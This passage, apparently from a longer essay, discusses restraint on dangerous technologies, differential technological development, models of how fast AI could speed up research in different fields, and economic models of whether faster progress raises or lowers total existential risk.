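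Bostrom points out that a civilization can obtain a capability without using it. If Sandberg's reading is right, it can do so without building anything, as long as it could build what it wanted. The conjecture therefore gives more reason to expect that people will know how to make a dangerous technology than that they will make it, and no reason to expect that they will use it widely.

How much it helps to skip or postpone a discovery depends on the hazard. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" example, the harm requires wide use, so people can know how to cause the damage and still be safe. In his "easy nukes" example, the knowledge alone makes the world unsafe, since everyone has the materials. If an experiment could destroy the planet by accident, people have to stop before they run it once.

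Real nuclear weapons fall in between. Bostrom says spies helped the Soviet Union get its bomb, but that the Soviets would have built one without them within another year or two. Controls on materials and equipment, together with political pressure, have done more than secrecy to keep the number of nuclear states down to nine.

### Relinquishment

In a Wired article, Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, argued that people should give up some kinds of research (Joy, 2000). He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He considered building a shield against each, but thought the shields would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threats. For example, the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed tiny machines that would protect the biosphere like an immune system. Joy feared they might attack it instead, as in an autoimmune disease.

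The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that useful and dangerous knowledge are too entangled to give up only the dangerous part. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) quotes Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who argued that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy, so nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good. Kaczynski wanted to get rid of all of it. Kurzweil also expected a ban on a whole field to drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. But he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

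Bostrom's position is close to Kurzweil's. Bostrom thinks stopping all invention is hopeless, but he would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs becoming easier to produce.

### Three attempts at restraint

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared it might cause cancer in people. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) recounts that a colleague telephoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but abandoned the experiment a few months later.

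In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the moratorium covered two kinds of experiments: giving bacteria types of resistance they did not already have, and joining animal virus genes to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California, partly lifted the moratorium and agreed to proceed with caution. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued safety guidelines for every institution it funded. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and that the NIH later loosened them because fears of monstrous microbes had been greatly overstated.

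The pause held, but it lasted only about seven months, didn't require anyone to give up anything valuable permanently, and depended on a fairly small scientific community. Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports the view that cheap and widely available tools would make such a meeting hard to repeat, though some biologists have recently called for a moratorium on mirror life.

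Governments went further with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, and Joy treats this as the model for relinquishment. The weapons would have taken an enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then have copied them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and 188 states have joined. Imperiale and Casadevall note that in fifty years there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another. But the treaty has no means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast weapons program while a member. The lack of attacks may also be partly because germs are hard to aim and can spread back to the attacker's own population.

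Human germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR made this look practical, scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s. *Trust in Science*, which compares the episodes, reports that they held informal discussions, published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then held a larger conference. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, which may deter imitators, but a single laboratory had been enough to break the ban.

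Sandberg looked at many other bans, including those on margarine and blinding lasers, and found that none was completely effective. Bans do better when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places. Bostrom notes in *Existential Risks* that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but with destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild, one violation could end humanity.

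The historical record may make restraint look less effective than it is. Bostrom notes that if scientists completely suppressed a discovery, the public might never hear about it. On the other hand, a technology that people seem to have given up may only be delayed.

### Whether one protector could hold out

Competition is the usual reason restraint fails. A company or country that expects a rival to go ahead has little reason to wait. Restraint can also fail among well-meaning groups, a problem Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. If many groups independently judge whether a risky project is worthwhile, the one that most overestimates its value is likely to go ahead, and this becomes more likely as the number of groups grows.

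A protector that directed nearly all research would remove much of this pressure. When Bostrom wrote in 2002 that airtight bans would be exceedingly difficult, he was describing a world with many autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance. A dominant protector might change both conditions. Research could then continue indefinitely while one capability remained unobtained, and the completion conjecture would be false.

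But the protector would have to keep making the same decision, and small risks add up over the years as they do over draws from the urn. If there is one chance in a thousand each year that it changes its mind, makes a mistake or loses control of a laboratory, the chance of failure is about 3 percent over thirty years and about 50 percent over 700. Postponing a discovery for a few decades is therefore much easier than preventing it forever. To have a real chance of preventing it forever, the protector would need to make the yearly risk shrink quickly enough over time.

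General knowledge can also make a dangerous weapon easier for others to develop, especially if the protector directs most research but not all of it. Suppose everyone else can do 10,000 researcher-years of work annually, and a certain weapon would take a million. They would need a century even if they worked on nothing else. If the protector then releases scientific instruments that make the job a thousand times easier, they would need only about five weeks, even if the protector had never worked on the weapon or mentioned it to anyone.

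The protector could keep the instruments and hand out only finished products, such as medicines. That would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but people would depend on the protector for nearly everything new. They would have trouble checking whether it was withholding something for their safety or its own convenience.

A protector may need to study a hazard to defend against it. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the United States and the Soviet Union researched biological weapons and countermeasures at the same time in the 1950s. A protector that designs a vaccine may have to learn what makes a pathogen dangerous. It would then know a good deal about making the weapon, and its notes could leak even if it never built one. Broad defenses avoid some of this risk. Sandberg suggests working on vaccines against whole classes of pathogens, which might not require anyone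 to create the worst member of the class.

### Changing the order of arrival

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development, and later pointed out that it makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually arrive.

Suppose a weapon is due in 2060 and a working defense in 2065, leaving a five-year window of exposure. If people delay the weapon by two years and bring the defense forward by three, the window closes even though both technologies still arrive. As a historical example, Sandberg argues that people had no strong reason to develop long-range sea travel before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

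Some scientists say that if they don't make a dangerous discovery, someone else will. Bostrom replies that their work must affect the timing at least a little, since otherwise it would be a waste of effort. If an undefended hazard carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, delaying the hazard by a month without delaying the defense avoids about 1 percentage point of risk.

Some protective technologies make the dangerous technology itself safer. Since the 1960s, for example, code locks have made it harder to use an American nuclear weapon without authorization, although Sandberg cites a report that the military may have set the codes to all zeros. Others protect people without changing the dangerous technology, as seat belts do. Still others are substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses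 low-emission energy as an example of how timing can reduce harm. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. Early support for a substitute can therefore make it much cheaper later.

Speeding up protection also requires less agreement than a ban, which a single dissenter can break. One funder can start work on a vaccine that everyone else has overlooked. Sandberg considers this the good side of the unilateralist's curse.

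### The Collingridge dilemma

People have to know which technologies to slow down, and they often find out late. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so well established that changing it is slow and expensive. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, showed poor foresight when he was asked whether his gun would make war more terrible and said it would make war impossible.

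Some dangers are easier to see early. Sandberg points out that before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could tell it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. A superintelligence might recognize many more dangers this early, but it would also speed up research, leaving less time between the first warning and when a technology becomes hard to control.

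Winickoff and Pfotenhauer, in a chapter for the OECD, recommend governing technologies during development rather than afterward. One of their tools is the test bed, where developers and the public try out a technology together. Test beds could ease the dilemma for products whose harms first appear on a small scale, but they would not help with an experiment that destroys everything the first time it goes wrong.

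### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, worries about who would be in charge of skipping or postponing discoveries. His alternative is to build technologies that favor defense over attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He calls this d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He first proposed it in an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023) and developed it further in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025).

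Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042, with most of the defenses against it in place before anyone has seen it. Air filters slow it down. Within a day of scientists identifying its genetic sequence, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it. About 60 percent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home if they test positive. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. The outbreak is over in two months.

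Buterin warns that in a world where attack is easier than defense, someone may take on the role of protector and then stay in power permanently. A central authority can also create the danger itself, for example when governments fund risky research on viruses. These are good reasons to want defenses that ordinary people can run for themselves. But d/acc works only where such defenses exist. No household device can stop a nuclear explosion, so if nuclear weapons were easy to make, people would still need something like the central control that Buterin distrusts.

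He also doubts that anyone can hold technology back for long, because in a world without totalitarian control, whoever cheats most will get ahead. But he takes seriously the objection that, if superintelligence is only a few years away, people will have to slow down dangerous work as well as speed up defenses. If legal liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorization every week.

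Such a pause could be very valuable for defenses that are slow to deploy. It would hold back research that depends on computing while workers continued to install air filters and manufacture protective equipment. It would also give three organizations a great deal of power, which fits awkwardly with the rest of d/acc.

### When no defense is coming

Changing the order of arrival works best when a good defense will eventually exist. Bostrom admits that it does not by itself solve vulnerabilities that last a long time because protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or those in which destruction keeps the advantage even at technological maturity. In the earlier example, the latter would mean that the weapon is due in 2060 and the defense never arrives. Delaying the weapon until 2062 would give people two more years of safety, and perhaps time to improve policing or international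 cooperation, but the exposure window would still have no end.

A protector facing a hazard like this would have to prevent people from building or using the weapon for as long as civilization lasted. Even a small yearly chance of failure would be too high unless it kept shrinking. If the protector knew in advance that no defense was possible, it could concentrate on keeping the weapon out of reach instead of spending decades looking for a defense.

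## How fast research could go, and which parts of it speed up

Changing the order in which technologies arrive is harder when they arrive in quick succession. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of progress in a decade, using a standard economic model of how the amount of research affects the pace of invention.

### The model

The model has one equation:

growth of technology = α × (research effort)^λ × (technology level)^(−β)

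The technology level measures productivity, or how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labor and equipment. The left side is the rate at which that level rises. Research effort is the number of researchers, with AI systems counted as the number of people who would contribute as much. α is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The exponent λ accounts for crowding, since researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.75, a hundred times the effort makes progress about 32 times faster. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 2.4, the same effort yields about a fifth as much growth once the technology level has doubled. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of progress stayed roughly the same. Because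 the two effects are hard to separate, they assumed a value for λ and then derived β from such data.

To make progress ten times faster at a given technology level, (research effort)^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort must then keep growing because ideas get harder to find. In the model, 4 percent more effort each year sustains today's pace, so sustaining ten times that pace takes 40 percent more each year. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times.

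This calculation treats research as pure thought. To include laboratories, equipment and manual work, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace research effort with (thought)^0.7 × (physical inputs)^0.3. They use 0.7 because pay for researchers and other staff makes up about 70 percent of research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, tenfold faster progress needs 10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75)) times as much thought, or about 80 times. Thought must then grow by 57 percent a year to keep up the pace. The total increase in thought over the decade is roughly 7,000-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold.

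### Where the effort would come from

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. This combined two trends: the computing needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the stock of computing hardware was growing about 2.5-fold. The estimate assumes that all the gains go into running more copies of the models, that research keeps its share of the hardware, and that twice as many copies do twice as much research.

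For the decade after AI matches human researchers, they give two projections. In the conservative one, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in total. This assumes power shortages have stopped the largest training runs from growing, efficiency and hardware are improving more slowly, and AI does not set off a self-reinforcing cycle of better software. In the aggressive one, that cycle occurs and effort keeps growing 25-fold a year. They consider the cycle about as likely as not.

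Even the conservative projection gives more than 300 years of progress in ten years if progress depends only on thought. That is only about three times the progress that a 620-fold increase in effort would bring, for about 16,000 times the effort, so the model already includes severe diminishing returns. The decade begins when AI matches human researchers, and several years could pass before the extra effort shows up in technology.

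Counting copies may understate the change, because the systems would probably also become more capable. But it could overstate the change if they became cheaper without becoming more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models that case and finds that the tasks only humans can do eventually limit the rate of progress. That objection is much weaker once there is a superintelligence, which by definition can do nearly all intellectual tasks.

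A second objection applies to superintelligence too. In the equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Somebody has to devise, install and test improvements, and later improvements depend on the results of earlier ones. Many copies of one AI may also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

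In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the projected speedup depends on the formula relating research effort to progress, a point they credit to Trammell. They replace effort raised to a power with a logarithm of effort, chosen so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect as in the original equation. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times faster, compared with about 180,000 times faster in the original equation. Both figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that once this is included, the logarithmic version no longer clearly produces a century of progress in a decade. Past data provide little evidence about which formula holds at that scale, since effort has grown only about twentyfold since 1930.

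Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technology explosion. Its speed would depend on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing up research, for example with simulators that let many teams test changes at once. If those tools improve as fast as effort grows, the usual forecast holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or growth rises to a higher rate and stays there. Hardly anyone has measured which is more likely.

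### What thinking faster does not speed up

Some research has to wait for things to happen. Cells take time to divide, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner. In other work, researchers wait for a rare material or for time on an instrument that only a few laboratories own.

Institutions also cause delays. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for research on people, animals and dangerous germs, and legal agreements for sharing data and materials. Many of these take months. Emergencies don't always remove such delays. A US advisory committee met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice.

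MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to reduce such delays. AI researchers could get more out of old data and simulate many experiments instead of running them. When a real experiment was unavoidable, it might be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to design it and analyze the results. People could move into laboratory work under AI direction, and robots could later replace them.

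Better planning would probably save a lot of time in ordinary laboratories, where many experiments fail or are uninformative. Simulations can help less with what nobody knows yet, because they leave out whatever their developers don't know about, and this limit matters more for dangerous research. A simulation of the Castle Bravo bomb that treated one lithium isotope as inert would have given the same wrong yield as the bomb designers' calculations. More thought can help researchers decide which assumptions to check, but they would still have to measure how the isotope reacts.

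### From mathematics to particle physics

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, compares fields by how much of their research time goes into thinking. If thinking took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go ten times as fast in a field where thinking now takes 90 percent of the time, but only twice as fast where it takes half. Duraisamy puts mathematics at perhaps 90 percent, since it needs little equipment beyond a whiteboard and a laptop.

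Software research can move almost as fast as mathematics when a program can be run and tested in seconds. Research on AI itself is slower, because testing an idea may mean training a large model. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes the worry that, with a fixed supply of computing power, progress will slow once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can. This matters for other fields too, because the projections of AI research effort depend on AI continuing to improve.

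AI speeds up some parts of molecular design more than others. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) estimate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* how long several advances would have taken at the earlier pace. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins rose from about 14 percent to 32 percent. At that rate, researchers would have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2070s. AI also found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken researchers about 160 years at their earlier rate of about 2,500 a year.

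Computers can predict new compounds and protein shapes, but a chemist still has to make a compound before anyone can use it, and knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to tell what it will do in a patient. Prediction can shorten the list of candidates enormously, while the work on each remaining candidate takes nearly as long as before.

High-energy physics would speed up less than most fields. Theorists might get much faster, but choosing between their theories can require a new machine. The Large Hadron Collider took almost 14 years from approval to first beam. Even if an AI could design its successor in an afternoon, people or robots would still have to dig the tunnel and make the magnets.

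### The pace in late 2026

By at least one measure, mathematics has sped up by more than Duraisamy's factor of ten. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and at least 68 times the average rate for those years. The earlier record for a single year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

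The work was also cheap. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the 372 were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. They put the average cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly doing something harder than searching for counterexamples.

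Duraisamy's rule underestimated this partly because it describes the time one project takes, whereas AI can work on thousands of problems at once. The count may also exaggerate how fast mathematics can keep advancing, because the problems on the list had accumulated over decades, and at the recent rate the other 68 would be solved in about a year.

New theorems don't immediately become new technology either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas behind them would eventually be useful.

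Nobody has published a comparable count for laboratory science. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* why the same methods work less well there. A computer can check a proposed proof at almost no cost, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and may only partly answer the question.

Automated laboratories address this problem. An AI proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes one such system, built with Ginkgo Bioworks, that cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a robot scientist called Eve studies baker's yeast. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till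 nya upptäckter* (2026), Eve identifies its own questions, proposes experiments to answer them, and has made new biological findings.

The newest systems handle longer and more varied work. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, from October 2026, describes AI agents that worked with laboratory robots to find proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. In November, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoDNA appeared in *Nature*. Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that the system coordinated more than 20 kinds of instruments through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments.

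These results show that AI can run a laboratory and design molecules that work in it, but not that biology has sped up as mathematics has. A 40 percent saving is useful, but it isn't decades of progress, and the number of steps a robot completes is a poor measure of how much anyone learned. The Stanford scientists who built Biomni, an AI research assistant, started from the view that biomedical discovery is getting slower and more expensive. Moran, in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time*, reports that Biomni does expert-level work faster than people do, which helps most where analysis is the slow part. The robots still need people. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026), Sisson describes laboratories that run around the clock and asks whether anyone can trust them to get things right.

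We should expect laboratory results to lag whether or not an explosion is coming, because automated laboratories are few and new, whereas any data center can run an AI that does mathematics. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the claim that fields will speed up unevenly much better than it supports any figure for how much technology as a whole will speed up.

### The case against an explosion

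Many economists accept that AI will take over a large share of research but doubt that growth will explode, because of the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. They call the scarce tasks "weak links." Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

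The equation with physical inputs cannot represent weak links of this kind, because in it enough thought can make up for any shortage of laboratories. The alternative is to assume that thought can only partly replace equipment. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's version. One estimate for labor and capital across the whole economy is 0.4 to 0.5.

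Suppose the figure for research is 0.5 and the split is still 70 percent thought and 30 percent physical inputs. With the laboratories fixed, even infinite thought could raise total research effort only to 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times its present level. Since 3.3^0.75 is about 2.5, progress could be at most about two and a half times faster. No amount of thought could make it ten times faster, which took 80 times the thought in the earlier version.

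Jones and Tonetti fit a model to American data. In it, if AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that limit output.

The best reply to the pessimistic calculation is that the number of laboratories would grow. If thought became almost free, equipment would be the scarce input, and investors would pay heavily for more of it. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories build more factories and double in number about every two and a half years. If laboratories and robots did the same, there would be 16 times as many after a decade. That would raise the calculation's ceiling from two and a half times today's pace of research to about 20 times, before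 allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes another reply, a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists regard bottlenecks as a serious constraint on growth.

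If we assume a superintelligence exists, part of this dispute is settled. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, people keep doing many tasks for decades, including intellectual ones that a superintelligence would do better. The physical weak links remain, so the speed of the explosion would depend mainly on how fast robots and laboratories could multiply and how many experiments simulation could replace. Work that nobody can divide or hurry, such as observing a slow disease, would still take its usual time.

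### Which hazards come first

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. They add in a footnote that the average can mislead, because a field that becomes very productive may also shrink as a share of the economy. The average is even less informative about danger, since a century of progress in mathematics and software would bring few of the hazards of a century of progress in biology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* criticizes work on what might hold back superintelligence's effects for mostly using economic measures like this one.

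The earliest hazards are likely to come from problems where a computer can check the answer cheaply. Generous and colleagues use the term "scientific strip-mining" for having AI generate and test large numbers of ideas on such problems. In their example, half a dozen mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search makes sense even if each idea has only a tiny chance of working. The same reasoning applies to designing explosive charges and to finding the submarines that both sides in a nuclear standoff rely on for retaliation.

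Code-breaking may already be an example. The news page AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* carries a Washington Post story, which it labels a rumor, that technology companies are speeding up encryption upgrades after American intelligence warned of an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. Digital attacks like this could do great harm before physical technology changes much. Jones argues that weak links may speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. An AI superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

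Designed toxins and germs would probably come later, because an attacker has to make and test them. The delay may be shorter than it is for medicine, since a secret weapons program wouldn't wait for an ethics board or a drug regulator. Hazards that depend on large new machines, such as an accelerator that reaches higher energies than any before it, should come later still. People can see such a machine being built for years, so a protector would get more warning of it than of an attack worked out on a computer.

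## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

If research speeds up, dangerous inventions arrive sooner, but so do protective ones, and people spend less time exposed to dangers they can't yet control. Economists have modeled which effect is larger, and in several of their models faster progress lowers total risk. The result depends largely on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it.

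### Adding up the risk

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, provided none has happened yet. Adding it up over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X = ∫ δ dt, and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is e^(−X). For example, a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year adds 0.1 to X over a century, and the chance of surviving that century is about 90 percent. X can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. If X is 2, the chance of survival is about 14 percent.

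If the hazard rate stays constant forever, at any level above zero, then X, the hazard rate summed over all time, is infinite and catastrophe is certain to come eventually. A falling hazard rate is not always enough to prevent this. If the rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, X is still infinite, but if it falls in proportion to 1/t², X is finite and civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

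In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk comes from remaining in a condition, such as a standoff between nuclear powers, and grows with the time spent there. Step risk comes from making a particular advance, such as running an experiment for the first time. People face it once, however long they wait beforehand. The same invention can bring both. The first nuclear tests carried whatever step risk there was of an unforeseen reaction, and the arsenals that followed have posed a state risk ever since.

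### Why speed lowers state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world that has only state risk. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology, A, which includes both dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as making vaccines. Research raises A through every level in turn. When technology advances at speed dA/dt, it takes a time of dA/(dA/dt) to rise by a small amount dA. Substituting this for dt gives

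X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Each level of technology therefore adds to X its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend at that level. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year across a range of levels. Crossing that range in 50 years adds 0.1 to X, while crossing it ten times faster adds only 0.01.

In the faster version, risk would be higher over the next few years but not in total. People living through it might still think it was the more dangerous one, because they would see the hazard rate climb more steeply. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might drop, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the dirty industrialization again, and repeating them enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

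All this matters only if survival is possible. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, X is infinite, and a temporary speedup changes when the catastrophe happens but not how probable it is. A permanent speedup could make X finite, but stopping progress forever makes it infinite.

A reader in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the argument may break down if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. Whether it does depends heavily on the time horizon. In an invented example where today's hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year and getting past the peak would add 2 to X, a civilization that stays where it is has an 82 percent chance of lasting 2,000 years, while one that goes ahead has a 14 percent chance of reaching safety. But the first civilization will eventually be destroyed, and the second may last indefinitely. The mathematics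 therefore favors going ahead only for someone who puts great weight on the very distant future. The reader also points out that people could instead spend more on safety without slowing growth.

### When safeguards don't speed up

The derivation requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which policies and protective tools improve with calendar time, regardless of the pace of research. The hazard rate in this case is the technology level multiplied by a factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)².

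Suppose the hazard rate starts at 10 percent a century. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), with t in centuries, the hazard rate falls fast enough that X, its integral over all future time, is 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82 percent. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the hazard rate still falls, but so slowly that X is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

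A technology explosion could resemble the counterexample more than the original model. Factories, treaties and public health agencies would probably speed up less than research. Whether faster progress lowers total risk would then depend on how much of the protection comes from research rather than from these slower sources.

### Richer societies can buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safeguards to depend on wealth rather than follow a fixed schedule, because richer people will pay more for them. They call the result an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrializes and falls once its people can afford to clean it up.

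In this part of the model, A is the most that society could consume, and x is the share it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like disease monitoring or by banning profitable but dangerous processes. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

More technology raises the hazard rate if x stays the same. But because β is greater than α, a society can lower the hazard rate by keeping its consumption at the old level and devoting all its new capacity to safety. At first the best policy is to give up no consumption for safety, since people are poor and value extra consumption highly. As they grow richer, they have more to lose and value an extra dollar less, so the best policy is to give up a growing share of what they could consume.

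How quickly they do so depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. In this model, civilization can survive only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from economic research. They set today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year, and in their simulation it rises for about 25 years before it falls. It eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

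The chance of survival from today is about 65 percent. An instant ten-year jump in progress raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. Expecting faster growth can raise it further by making the future more valuable, which justifies more spending on safety now.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, in which risk came from consumption. According to *Summary*, a forum post on his paper *High risk, low reward*, he thinks technological growth plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If so, it isn't clear that people could make themselves safer by consuming less. A country can cut pollution by burning less coal, but lower consumption doesn't make a published recipe for a pathogen less dangerous.

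Trammell and Aschenbrenner now tie the hazard rate to technology and believe this version withstands the criticism. It does answer the narrow complaint, but it assumes that β is greater than α, meaning that extra safety spending can always outweigh the danger new technology adds. That assumption fails if some weapon has no affordable defense. A technology explosion would also weaken the link between danger and wealth. Software and molecular design may advance quickly while houses, hospitals and factories grow more slowly, and people could then face the weapons of 2120 with incomes closer to those of 2040.

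Society may also fail to choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current spending to reduce existential risk is far too low even if we discount the future at ordinary rates.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what happens if nobody pays for safety. Most of their scenarios involve AI with the wrong goals, but one could apply to AI with good intentions. They expect even a superhuman AI to be limited in how well it can predict the effects of its actions, so the side effects of growth could build up unnoticed. In one version, the hazard rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. They expect an AI-run economy to grow roughly as fast as computing power has historically grown, at 20 to 30 percent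 a year, compared with 1.75 percent without AI. A year of growth at 25 percent would then add as much to the hazard rate as about 14 years at 1.75 percent.

Extinction is certain in this scenario because the hazard rate never falls, which is also true in the slower economy. Speed isn't the cause, since the faster economy also spends a fourteenth as long at each level of consumption. Speed mainly affects when extinction happens, which still matters to the people who would have lived in the meantime. If people can still correct the AI's goals once they notice the danger, Growiec and Prettner expect the AI to take the risk into account, and the Kuznets curve returns.

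### When inventing is the danger

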